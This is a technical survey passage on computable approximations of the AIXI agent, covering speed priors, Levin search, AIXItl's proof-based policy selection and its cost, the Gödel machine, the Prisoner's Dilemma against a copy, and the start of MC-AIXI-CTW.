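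There is also no general way to compute how long to wait before trusting the current choice. Leike and Hutter build a reference machine that gives most of its weight to a world where going left gives a reward of ½ forever, while going right gives a reward of 1 forever if a certain program halts and ends the world if it doesn't. To stay within 1/9 of the best value, AIXI has to go right if and only if the program halts. A program that could compute the waiting time could therefore solve the halting problem, so on this machine the necessary wait grows faster than any computable function.

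A real agent has to act at some point. If a computable rule decides when to stop calculating, the agent is itself computable, and every computable agent fails badly in some computable environment. Limit computability therefore shows that more computing time eventually helps, but it doesn't establish how good the agent is after a year of computing. The same is true of limit-computable reflective oracles, which some AIXI variants use to model themselves.

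### Missing probability as death

The recursive value counts no reward after an environment ends. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret an environment's missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. A policy chooses an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. They prove that an agent assigns such an environment the same value as one where, instead of dying, it enters a permanent state with reward 0.

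Whether the agent seeks or avoids death therefore depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. An agent that knows its environment and earns 0.5 per step while alive will avoid death, which is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes life worth −0.5 per step but leaves death at 0, so the agent seeks death if it can. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that a system would destroy itself once it became competent enough. They concede that such an agent would be dangerous in its own right.

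AIXI also has trouble learning that it is in danger. If each step carries a 10% risk of death, AIXI weighs the true environment against one with the same percepts but no risk. Each step it survives multiplies the true environment's relative weight by 0.9, so after 50 steps that weight is about 0.005 of its starting value. Only dying would be evidence for the risk, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated risk of death goes to zero along the history it experiences. It may still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

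### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to goals other than the sum of rewards. The agent maximises a utility function over whole histories, so someone has to say what a history that breaks off is worth. (The function must be continuous, or there may be no best policy. If only the first press of a button counts and pays 1 − 1/t at step t, waiting one more step is always better.)

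They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops printing may simply have no further prediction to offer, while the world goes on. On this reading, the missing probability could belong to any continuation of the history. The semimeasure ν then stands for a whole set of ordinary probability distributions, called its core, each of which gives every event at least the probability that ν does. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which here equals the expected utility under the worst distribution in the core:

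$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\in\mathrm{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp.$$

If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever. This has the same value as death, so the Choquet value equals the recursive value.

Treating missing probability as death or as ignorance can lead to different choices when 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 with no risk, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 on either reading. If missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3,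 so the agent prefers action 2. On the ignorance reading, unlike the death reading, subtracting 1 from every reward cannot change what the agent does, because the worst-case value falls by the same amount for every policy.

The ignorance reading can also make value easier to compute. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, the optimal Choquet value at the start of the agent's life is also lower semicomputable. As a program computes more of the probability that ν gives to particular futures, it moves that probability from the worst case to those futures, so its estimate of the value never falls. If missing probability means death, which is worth 0, and rewards can be negative, a newly found future may be worth less than death. The estimate can then fall, and the value is not lower semicomputable in general.

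This does not directly give a better approximation to AIXI, because Leike and Hutter's nearly optimal agent only needed a limit-computable value, and updating on a history often destroys lower semicomputability anyway. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead.

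## Speed priors: charging programs for their running time

Solomonoff's predictor M is uncomputable because it gives a program the same weight however long the program takes to print the data. If slow programs get less weight, a predictor can stop running them before they finish. Levin's 1973 search method balances program length against running time, and speed priors use the same tradeoff to make predictions.

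### Levin's universal search

Levin search works on problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a number or finding a proof. It runs all programs and gives the short ones more time. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes it as a loop:

1. Start with a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Run each program p of up to log₂ t bits for t × 2^(−ℓ(p)) steps, where ℓ(p) is its length.
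3. Check the outputs, and stop if one of them is a correct solution.
4. Otherwise double t and go back to step 2.

With a budget of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. No program is the beginning of another, so the shares add up to at most 1,024 steps.

Suppose that a program of l bits solves the problem in t* steps, including the check. It gets enough time once the budget reaches T = 2ˡt*. The rounds up to that point take 2 + 4 + … + T steps, which is less than 2T, so

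$$\text{total time}<2^{\,l+1}\,t^*.$$

(The budget may jump past 2ˡt* instead of hitting it exactly, which at most doubles the total.)

If the solver takes one second, the bound is about 24 days for a 20-bit solver and 73 billion years for a 60-bit solver, which is shorter than eight characters of plain text. Chedid attributes the method's limited practical use to this factor. Hutter later reduced the factor to 5 for problems with provably correct and provably fast solvers, but his method adds an enormous constant to the running time.

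The factor depends on the solver but not on the size of the problem. So if P = NP, and some program therefore finds solutions to every solvable NP problem in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), Levin search would also find them in polynomial time, even if nobody ever identified the fast program.

Levin's *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* reports that Andrei Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract. Levin doubts that the constant must be enormous, because human brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet can prove Fermat's theorem. This is only a hunch, but Levin poses a precise version as an open question, asking whether every algorithm for a problem to which all other search problems reduce can be made ten times faster on infinitely many inputs.

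### From search to prediction

The search finds solutions in order of a quantity called Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length:

$$Kt(x)=\min_{p}\{\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)\}.$$

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 30, and a 25-bit program that takes eight steps scores 28. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. To find out whether Kt(x) is at most 30, we run every program of length l ≤ 30 bits for 2³⁰⁻ˡ steps. If none of them prints x within its limit, Kt(x) is greater than 30.

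Jürgen Schmidhuber turned Levin's schedule into a prior. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) postulates that the total probability of all strings that cannot be computed within time t should be inversely proportional to t. Each round of the search takes about twice as long as the one before, so it gets half the probability. *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) presented the result as a new measure of simplicity with computable predictions.

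Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compared Schmidhuber's prior, which they call S_Fast, with a variant of their own, S_Kt. Up to a constant factor in the case of S_Fast, the two are

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sums cover the programs that print x. In both, doubling a program's running time halves its weight. An extra bit of length also halves the weight in S_Kt, but quarters it in S_Fast. S_Fast counts length twice because a long program enters the schedule in a later round, which has less probability, and then gets a smaller share of that round.

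### How well speed priors predict

Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. Printing a million bits takes it 10¹² steps, and log₂ 10¹² is about 40. The program therefore contributes about 2⁻¹⁴⁰ to S_Kt, so the total log loss is at most about 140 bits. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit to the loss, so S_Kt makes at most about 140 mistakes in a million predictions. By the same argument, M makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

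Filan and colleagues prove that if some program prints the sequence in polynomial time, the number of errors each speed prior makes grows at most like log n.

For sources that involve chance, they have a result only for S_Kt. It requires that a polynomial-time program can calculate the source's probabilities to within a constant factor. If a predictor that knows the source makes L errors on average in n steps, S_Kt makes at most

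$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L\,D_n}$$

more, where Dₙ grows at most like log n. With Dₙ = 100 and L = 300,000 in a million steps, that is about 11,000 extra errors. The extra errors per step go to zero as n grows.

The proof fails for S_Fast because that prior counts length twice. A fair coin gives each string of n bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, but the proof guarantees only about 2⁻²ⁿ under S_Fast. The resulting bound allows an extra loss of n bits, which is too weak to guarantee anything useful. Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast lacks the stronger property, but leave the question open.

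### How long the predictions take

Filan and colleagues were also the first to bound the time needed to compute a speed prior to within a small relative error:

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n bits | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
| Strings from a sequence printed in polynomial time | polynomial | exponential |

These are upper bounds, from algorithms that run the search schedule until the remaining programs can add too little probability to matter. After k rounds, the remaining programs can add at most 2⁻ᵏ to S_Fast. For S_Kt, the proven limit is only about 2/k, because so many long programs might finish soon after the machine reads them. A 20-bit string may have a probability of only about one in a million under S_Kt, so the algorithm may need millions of rounds, each twice as long as the last. For S_Fast, around 40 rounds are enough, which take roughly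 a trillion steps, ignoring smaller factors.

The algorithms that the table lists as "polynomial" can also be very slow. For a sequence printed by an l-bit program, the algorithm for S_Fast takes about 4ˡ times as long as the program itself, which is a factor of 10¹² for a 20-bit program and 10³⁶ for a 60-bit one. Filan and colleagues describe their algorithms as "impractical-seeming".

Neither prior can be computed in polynomial time on all strings. If one could, the diagonal argument used against computable predictors would produce a polynomial-time sequence on which its every guess is wrong. This would contradict the fact that both priors learn to predict all such sequences.

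A predictor can avoid this by learning fewer sequences. Filan and colleagues cite a method, published by Vladimir Vovk in 1989, that runs in polynomial time, but its user must choose a time limit for the sources in advance. The method has no guarantee for sources that need more time. S_Kt covers every polynomial limit at once, but it takes more computing time.

### A short program that is too slow

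Charging for time can reverse the ranking of two hypotheses. Suppose that two programs have printed all the data so far but disagree about the next bit:

| | Slow program | Fast program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 40 bits | 70 bits |
| Running time | 2⁶⁰ steps | 2¹⁰ steps |
| Weight in M | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁷⁰ |
| Weight in S_Kt | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰ |
| Weight in S_Fast | 2⁻¹⁴⁰ | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ |

M favours the slow program by a billion to one, while S_Kt favours the fast one by a million to one. S_Fast still favours the slow program, by about a thousand to one, because it penalises the fast program's 30 extra bits more heavily than S_Kt does. If the slow program is the true source, S_Kt will assign high probability to the wrong next bit.

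S_Kt will not stay wrong, though, because that bit rules out the fast program. The total penalty for a slow start is only the logarithm of the extra time, here at most 60 bits. Similarly, if simulating 50 quantum bits on an ordinary computer takes about 2⁵⁰ steps, the penalty is about 50 bits.

The harm to prediction lasts when the program keeps getting slower. If printing n bits takes 4ⁿ steps, the program's weight in S_Kt falls by a factor of four with each new bit, while the combined weight of programs that treat the data as coin tosses only halves, apart from a slowly growing factor. Unless some faster program prints the same sequence, S_Kt will keep predicting it as if it were random, whereas M's total loss is at most the program's length in bits. Whether this is a serious loss depends on whether such sequences occur in nature, which can't be determined from the priors' definitions.

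### Structure that a limited observer cannot find

Speed priors penalise a program's running time but not the time needed to find the program. For example, a cipher can turn a secret 128-bit key into a long stream of random-looking bits. A program that contains both the cipher and the key runs quickly, so it has a reasonable weight in S_Kt, and S_Kt's predictions of the stream soon become accurate. But calculating those predictions requires finding the key, and trying all 2¹²⁸ keys is infeasible.

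Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure information from the point of view of an observer who faces this problem. Let X be a random source of n-bit strings. The observer may use any program P that, within T steps, can calculate the probability of a string and generate samples. The best such program minimises

$$\ell(P)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big],$$

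the length of the program plus its average log loss. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the epiplexity of X, and its average loss the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. A source of fair coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A source that produces either 0101… or 1010… has little of both.

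The cipher's key is unknown, so the best program cannot contain it, and averaging over all possible keys would take too long. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has nearly maximal entropy for every polynomial-time observer, and almost no epiplexity. A million bits generated from a 128-bit key carry at most 128 bits of information in Claude Shannon's classical theory, which ignores computing time, but their entropy for a polynomial-time observer is nearly a million bits. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved.

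For an observer with limited time, computation can also create information. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned from the rules of its games and a short learning algorithm, without human games. Its trained network therefore has a short description in Kolmogorov's sense, however large it is, because rerunning the training would reproduce it. An observer without the time to do so gains a great deal from the finished network. Theorists have so far proved much less about how much structure there can be. Assuming one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, Finzi and colleagues show that epiplexity can grow at least like log n, which they concede is very modest compared with what real data seem to contain.

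Searching for the best program is intractable, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with neural networks. Their simplest estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. In their experiments, epiplexity correlates with how well models do on data unlike their training data, and they propose using it to choose training data. Their method doesn't provide a new predictor, since a network has to learn the data before anyone can measure the curve.

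### Learning as saved search time

Levin search starts from scratch on each problem. In 1985, Solomonoff proposed storing solutions to earlier problems so that new programs could refer to them by short names. Schmidhuber used this idea in the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, published in 2004, which reuses earlier solutions as it works through a series of tasks. If stored solutions shorten the description of a solver from 60 bits to 20, the bound on the search time falls from 73 billion years to 24 days.

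Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, extend this to systems that act partly at random, such as language models that reason step by step. They need a measure of time that lucky guesses cannot distort. Suppose a machine must find a 20-bit password. It could guess ten bits and try all 1,024 possibilities for the rest, which is quick but succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts. Achille and Soatto divide the time of a successful attempt by its probability, and get about a million steps, the same as for trying every password. For the best attempt h, they show that learning from data D reduces this "proper time" according to

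$$\log_2(\text{speed-up})=\ell(h)-\ell(h\mid D).$$

The right-hand side is how many bits shorter the data make the description of the solution. A prompt that shortens the description by ten bits can therefore make the search about 1,024 times faster.

How much time learning can save depends on the source of the tasks. If a process q generates both the training data and the new task independently, the logarithm of the speed-up is at most about K(q), the complexity of q. Tasks drawn from Solomonoff's universal prior would offer almost nothing to learn, because the prior has a short definition. Achille and Soatto conclude that learning saves the most time in a complex world. They assume that human text is complex enough for the gain to keep growing. This assumption rests on an empirical pattern called Hilberg's law, in which the information that one half of a text gives about the other grows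 as a power of the text's length.

An agent with unlimited time gains nothing from learning, because it can find every answer by brute force, as in chess. Achille and Soatto call such an agent a savant, and warn that larger models with larger compute budgets might come to rely on brute force. They recommend that training penalise the time a model takes.

Their theory does not supply a practical predictor either. It quantifies how much time the right information would save, but does not explain how to extract that information from data. It also assumes that the agent can check its answers. Achille and Soatto admit that this setting is narrow, because in most real problems the agent must also learn what counts as success.

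Even with a checker, drawing one complete attempt after another can take infinitely long on average, because some attempts are rare but extremely slow. Dividing each attempt's probability by its running time before sampling fixes this. However, the resulting distribution is close to S_Kt, which Filan and colleagues found takes doubly exponential time to compute. Achille and Soatto cite this result and suggest training a model to estimate an attempt's chance of success and its running time, but they only sketch the training scheme.

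## AIXItl: the best agent within a limit on time and program length

A computable agent has to limit both its search through the worlds that might explain its experience and its search through the actions it might take. Hutter's AIXItl limits both by considering only policies whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps per action. Its optimality theorem compares it with every such policy that has a proof that it never overestimates its expected reward. AIXItl itself takes about t × 2ˡ steps per action.

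### Cutting off AIXI's programs

The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep its equation and drop every world whose program is longer than l bits or needs more than t steps. Hutter worked out what such an agent would cost. For each possible future, it has to run up to 2ˡ programs for t steps. If there are |Y| actions and |X| percepts and the agent looks h steps ahead, choosing one action takes about

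$$(|Y|\,|X|)^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t$$

steps. With two actions, two percepts and ten steps of lookahead, there are already about a million futures.

An agent that knew which program was the true world would still have to go through all the futures, but with one program instead of 2ˡ. The cut-off agent, given 2ˡ times as long, can therefore match a brute-force planner that knows the world. This guarantee is weak because brute-force planners are poor agents. A chess position typically allows about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead for each side means checking about two trillion sequences. Good chess programs skip nearly all of them. The guarantee doesn't cover such programs, and one of them could beat the cut-off agent with a tiny fraction of the computing time.

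Limiting the worlds also excludes some that the agent needs. The chemistry of large molecules and a strong opponent's next move are both slow to calculate, yet a fast policy may do well in either case. The cut-off agent also restarts its calculation from scratch at every step, and Hutter doubts that any useful AI system works without storing intermediate results. The method does better at predicting bits, where the agent looks only one step ahead and planning adds almost no computation.

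### Policies that estimate their own value

AIXItl instead limits the policies, not the worlds. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter starts by assuming that some program of l bits acts intelligently with t steps per action, an assumption he calls the very basis of AI. If we run all programs of up to l bits for t steps each, that program will be among them. The difficulty is picking out its action from all the others in a limited time.

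The ideal measure of a policy p is its expected future reward under AIXI's own mixture of worlds:

$$V^{p}_{\xi}=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m).$$

The sum covers the world programs q that fit the history, and the rewards are the ones p would earn in q. No program can compute this number, so Hutter has each policy output an estimate of it, the claimed reward w, along with its action in every cycle.

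A policy could win every comparison by outputting an enormous w. Hutter therefore admits a policy only if there is a proof that w never exceeds $V^p_\xi$, in any cycle and after any history. He calls such a policy a valid approximation.

In the two-button example, world A has weight 2⁻⁸ and pays 0.5 for left, while world B has weight 2⁻¹⁰ and also pays 1 for right. With ten steps remaining, four policies might make the following claims:

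| Plan | World programs found | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | A | 5 × 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0195 |
| Always left | A and B | 5 × 2⁻⁸ + 5 × 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.0244 |
| Right once, then the better button | A | 4.5 × 2⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0176 |
| Right once, then the better button | A and B | 4.5 × 2⁻⁸ + 10 × 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.0273 |

(The numbers are small because Hutter doesn't divide by the total weight of the worlds that fit.)

AIXItl follows the last policy and presses right, as AIXI would. If no policy within the length and time limits finds world B, AIXItl presses left. A policy that presses right as a guess and claims a value of 0 is valid, but AIXItl never follows it.

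A program can approach the highest achievable $V_\xi$ from below if rewards are never negative and the value is not divided by the total weight. It could not do this for the normalised value. Hutter uses this to define a series of policies, each of which runs the approximation for longer than the last, then outputs its current estimate and the matching action. Each policy has a proof of validity, and their estimates approach the value of AIXI. He expects AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as its limits grow, but does not prove this.

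The complete agent has one more limit, $l_P$, on the length of proofs:

1. Go through all strings of $l_P$ bits, check which of them prove that some program is a valid approximation, and keep those programs.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, give every remaining program the history and t steps. If a program doesn't finish, set its claim to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to step 3.

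All the programs resume calculating from where they stopped in the previous cycle, including those that AIXItl did not follow. They also receive the actions that AIXItl took, since a program that would have acted differently so far may still have the best plan from here.

Proofs also let a policy account for worlds that it has no time to run. Suppose a short world program is very slow, and a longer one prints exactly the same percepts quickly. A policy in AIXItl can run the fast program alone and, with a proof that the two are equivalent, include the slow program's full weight in its claim. A speed prior would have reduced that weight. Hutter gives the digits of π as an example of output that both short, slow programs and long, fast ones can produce.

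### What the theorem compares

Hutter's theorem uses an order relation based on claims. Policy p is effectively at least as intelligent as policy p′ if

$$w^{p}_k\ge w^{p'}_k\quad\text{for every cycle }k\text{ and every history.}$$

The theorem states that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as any policy p that has at most l bits, uses at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits that it is a valid approximation. This holds because AIXItl runs p along with the others and always adopts the highest claim, so its claim is at least as high as p's.

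AIXItl can earn less reward than p without contradicting the theorem. Suppose p has a two-step plan worth 1, and AIXItl follows its first step. At the second step, p still chooses the right action but claims a value of only 0.05, which is valid because claims may be too low. Another policy can prove that its own plan is worth 0.1, so AIXItl switches to it and earns a tenth of what p would have earned.

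Hutter recognises a related problem, which is that a policy must be able to continue a strategy that another policy began. He compares this to taking over a chess game from another player halfway through. He expects little trouble in tasks made up of separate episodes, because replacing the player between games does no harm.

The restriction to provable claims excludes even more. A chess program or a trained neural network can play excellent moves without proving anything about its expected reward under a universal mixture. To compete inside AIXItl, either would need extra code that derives a high claim within the same limits on length and time. Hutter believes that, beyond a certain level of complexity, choosing good actions always involves some kind of justification. But he concedes that it may be impossible to turn this justification into a reasonable bound on $V_\xi$ in reasonable time.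 The restriction also excludes some valid policies because they have no proof of validity, or only proofs longer than $l_P$.

The LessWrong forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes a game in which this requirement might prevent learning. In each round the agent sees a random-looking string h of 512 bits and presses 0 or 1. It then sees a 256-bit string s that the standard hash function SHA-512 turns into h, and it receives a dollar if it pressed 1. Calculating h from s is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from h.

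The shortest explanation of the history is a program that stores each s and calculates h. But in the current round, a policy has not yet seen s, so it cannot prove that any such program fits. It can only use programs that store h directly, which need about 256 more bits and handle this round as an exception to the earlier pattern. On an unlucky reference machine, the shortest such program may also reverse the two buttons in the exceptional round. AIXItl would then press 0, even if it had won earlier rounds, because each new h is another exception.

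A commenter replied that the hash doesn't affect the reward, so AIXItl should do as well as if h and s were noise. This is probably right on an ordinary machine, since a program that keeps the reward rule is likely to be shorter than one that reverses it for a single round. But the post does identify a real weakness. After a million hashes, a person would assume that the next string is also a hash, while a policy in AIXItl gets no credit for this assumption until it can prove it.

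### The price of running every program

If no program is the beginning of another, there are at most 2ˡ programs of up to l bits. Running each of them for t steps takes at most

$$2^l\cdot t$$

steps per cycle, apart from a constant factor. For l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, this is about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, AIXItl would need 40 billion years to choose one action. Each program must also keep its intermediate results between cycles, so the memory needed grows with the number of programs.

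A hundred bits can store about 12 characters of plain text. For the agent to act once a second at the same computing speed, with a million steps per program, we would have to reduce l to 39 bits, which is less than five characters.

The setup takes longer still. It has to check $2^{l_P}$ strings, at about $l_P^2$ steps each. Since a proof has to include the program it is about, $l_P$ must be larger than l, usually far larger. Even if 1,000 bits (125 characters) were enough, the setup would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps, as many as the agent would use for its next 10²⁷¹ actions.

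AIXItl's program is short, since it consists of a fixed algorithm plus the numbers l, t and $l_P$. These three numbers take about 37 bits in the example. The length of an agent's program is therefore a poor guide to how much computation the agent needs.

AIXItl also exceeds the time limit imposed on the policies it is compared with. The theorem compares an agent that uses 2ˡt steps with agents that use t. With l = 39, a single policy given AIXItl's whole time budget could run about 550 billion times as long as any policy AIXItl evaluates, and the theorem doesn't rule out that it would do much better. AIXItl's advantage over the cut-off version of AIXI is that the policies it evaluates can use any method, not just brute-force planning, as long as they can prove their claims.

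Early readers disagreed about how serious a problem AIXItl's computation time was. Hutter's website preserves some of their messages as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One writer found the work more exciting in theory than in practice, because AIXItl must try every other program before it reaches the best one. Another thought the exponent could be small enough for human-level AI on ordinary chips, but gave no figure. The 39-bit limit makes this hard to believe for AIXItl as Hutter defined it. Hutter considers a direct implementation possible only for toy problems. He suggests replacing the exhaustive search through programs and proofs with cleverer methods, such as theorem provers or genetic algorithms, but expects that removing the factor 2ˡ while keeping the agent universal will be very difficult.

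### Two other methods that search for proofs

In a footnote, Hutter points to a theoretical way to remove the factor, an algorithm for all well-defined problems that he published in 2002. It starts from a program that is known to compute some function correctly but may be slow. Like Levin search, it looks for something faster, but it searches through proofs instead of running every candidate. It divides its time between three processes:

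- A tenth goes to searching for proofs that some other program computes the same function within a stated time.
- Another tenth goes to calculating what these time bounds are for the current input.
- The remaining 80% goes to running whichever program has the lowest bound so far, with a time allowance that doubles after each failed attempt.

Let p be any program that provably computes the function and provably takes at most $t_p(x)$ steps on input x. The algorithm's total time is at most

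$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot T_p(x)+c_p,$$

where $T_p(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound itself, and the constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from the doubling. The last allowance is less than $2t_p(x)$, all the allowances together come to less than $4t_p(x)$, and the process receives only 80% of the time.

The length of p no longer multiplies the running time. But the constant $c_p$ includes the time to find the proofs about p, which grows exponentially with their length. Finding a 1,000-bit proof again takes more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. We could apply the method to AIXItl, using AIXItl as the slow but correct program. This would remove the factor 2ˡ only if some much faster program provably chose the same actions, and nobody has shown that one exists. We couldn't apply it to AIXI, because there is no correct program to start from.

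Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary program that interacts with the world, and with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and its designers' assumptions about the environment. Part of the program searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would lead to higher expected utility than leaving the code unchanged and searching further. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite.

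Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the goal. The proof that justifies a rewrite compares making it now with waiting, which includes the possibility of finding a better one later. The machine therefore can't get stuck by accepting a small improvement that blocks a larger one, unless the axioms are wrong.

The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Many useful changes may be impossible to prove useful, or the proofs may take too long to find, and the machine then keeps running its initial program. That program can already work well, so the machine does not have to try 2ˡ policies at every step, but its performance may depend almost entirely on the program its designers gave it.

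### A game against its own copy

In early 2003, Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence that AIXItl fails at a task which people can solve. He wanted the task to be physically possible and intuitively fair, with success measured only by reward. Shane Legg guessed that it would involve true but unprovable statements like Gödel's. Yudkowsky said it did not, since AIXItl could learn from its rewards whatever rule the examiner used, and would probably do better than people. His objection was that AIXItl cannot take into account that other agents may decide the same way it does.

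The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they earn 3 each, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing.

Suppose AIXItl has learned these payoffs against opponents whose moves did not depend on its own, and now plays one round against an exact copy of itself. In the worlds that fit its history best, the opponent's move is already fixed. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects, so the highest claims come from policies that defect. The copy makes the same calculation, so both defect and earn 1. Two people who cooperate because they reason that identical minds will reach the same decision earn 3 each, and so do two very short programs that always cooperate.

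Unlike AIXI, AIXItl is computable, so its own mixture includes a world that contains it. But simulating a copy of AIXItl to predict its move takes about 2ˡt steps, and each policy has only t. Even a policy that predicted the move correctly would not cooperate if it treated the copy's move as independent of its own.

Yudkowsky proposed an alternative principle, which he called the Golden Law. In a May 2003 reply to Finney, he described it as choosing as if one's decision determined the output of one's whole decision process everywhere it runs. Finney had said that, as far as he knew, most game theorists consider cooperation irrational even though it leads to a greater payoff. Yudkowsky answered that those theorists were wrong about what rationality is.

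The comparison with the two cooperating programs is not entirely fair, because each agent faces a different opponent. Against a program that always cooperates, AIXItl would defect and earn 5. Hutter's theorem compares policies in the same worlds, so the game doesn't contradict it. But the game shows that having the highest claims in this sense is not enough to do well in a world that contains copies of the agent.

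Repeating the game can also change the result. Two deterministic copies with identical histories always make the same move, so each sees its opponent match every move it makes. A short program can describe such a world, with a reward of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. If AIXItl ever cooperates, its copy does so in the same round, both receive 3, and that program gains weight. This depends on the copies having exactly the same experience. If one sees a red wall and the other a blue one, their histories differ and they may act differently.

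A later critic on LessWrong objected that the games were chosen selectively, since almost any feature of a decision rule helps in some games and hurts in others. Another commenter replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual model of cooperation, not an obscure test.

Agents that search for proofs can still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code before they play. One such program cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Given enough time, it cooperates with a copy of itself, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system proves that a statement is true if provable, it also proves the statement. Here the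 statement is that both copies cooperate. Their code guarantees that this is true if it is provable, so a proof exists for both copies to find. AIXItl also searches for proofs, but only about a policy's expected reward, and it cannot read the other player's code.

### Programs that always finish

Susumu Katayama's Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), from 2018, is a family of AIXI variants that limits neither t nor l. It uses languages such as typed lambda calculi, whose rules reject any program that might run forever, so it doesn't have to stop Turing machines after t steps. Katayama considers UCAI more powerful than AIXItl because such a language can simulate a Turing machine with any given time limit, and UCAI has no limit on program length.

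There are infinitely many programs, but the total weight of the very long ones is small. If every program finishes, an agent can run enough of them to estimate the value of each action to any chosen precision. But it needs finer precision as its history grows. If the simplest program that fits the history has 100 bits, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the agent cannot ignore programs of about that length. Unless it finds a shortcut, it has to go through around 2¹⁰⁰ of them, and some take an extremely long time to finish.

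Such a language must also leave out some computable worlds, by the usual diagonal argument. One of these worlds calculates UCAI's next action and rewards any action except that one.

Theorists call 2ˡ a constant because l stays the same while the number of cycles grows. For an agent with a limited lifetime, a constant of 10³⁰ matters more than the growth rate. Hutter concedes that the theory seems to have moved the problem of AI to a different level, but he considers it progress to reduce the problem to purely computational questions.

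The proof of his theorem also requires no understanding of intelligent programs, only a list that contains all the candidates. It would hold even if good policies were extremely rare, and it doesn't help anyone find one. The factor 2ˡ comes from not knowing which program on the list is the right one. A designer who knew the 100 bits of a good policy could run that program alone, and would need a million steps for each action instead of 10³⁶.

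## MC-AIXI-CTW: an approximation that runs on ordinary computers

AIXItl is slow because it runs every program on its list separately. An agent can be faster if it considers a smaller class of worlds with enough in common that one calculation covers them all. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) describes an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that uses such a class to approximate AIXI on an ordinary workstation. The agent keeps the form of AIXI's equation but replaces its two computationally demanding parts. Context tree weighting, a method from data compression, replaces the mixture over all programs, and Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, replaces exhaustive planning.

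### Updating every tree along one path

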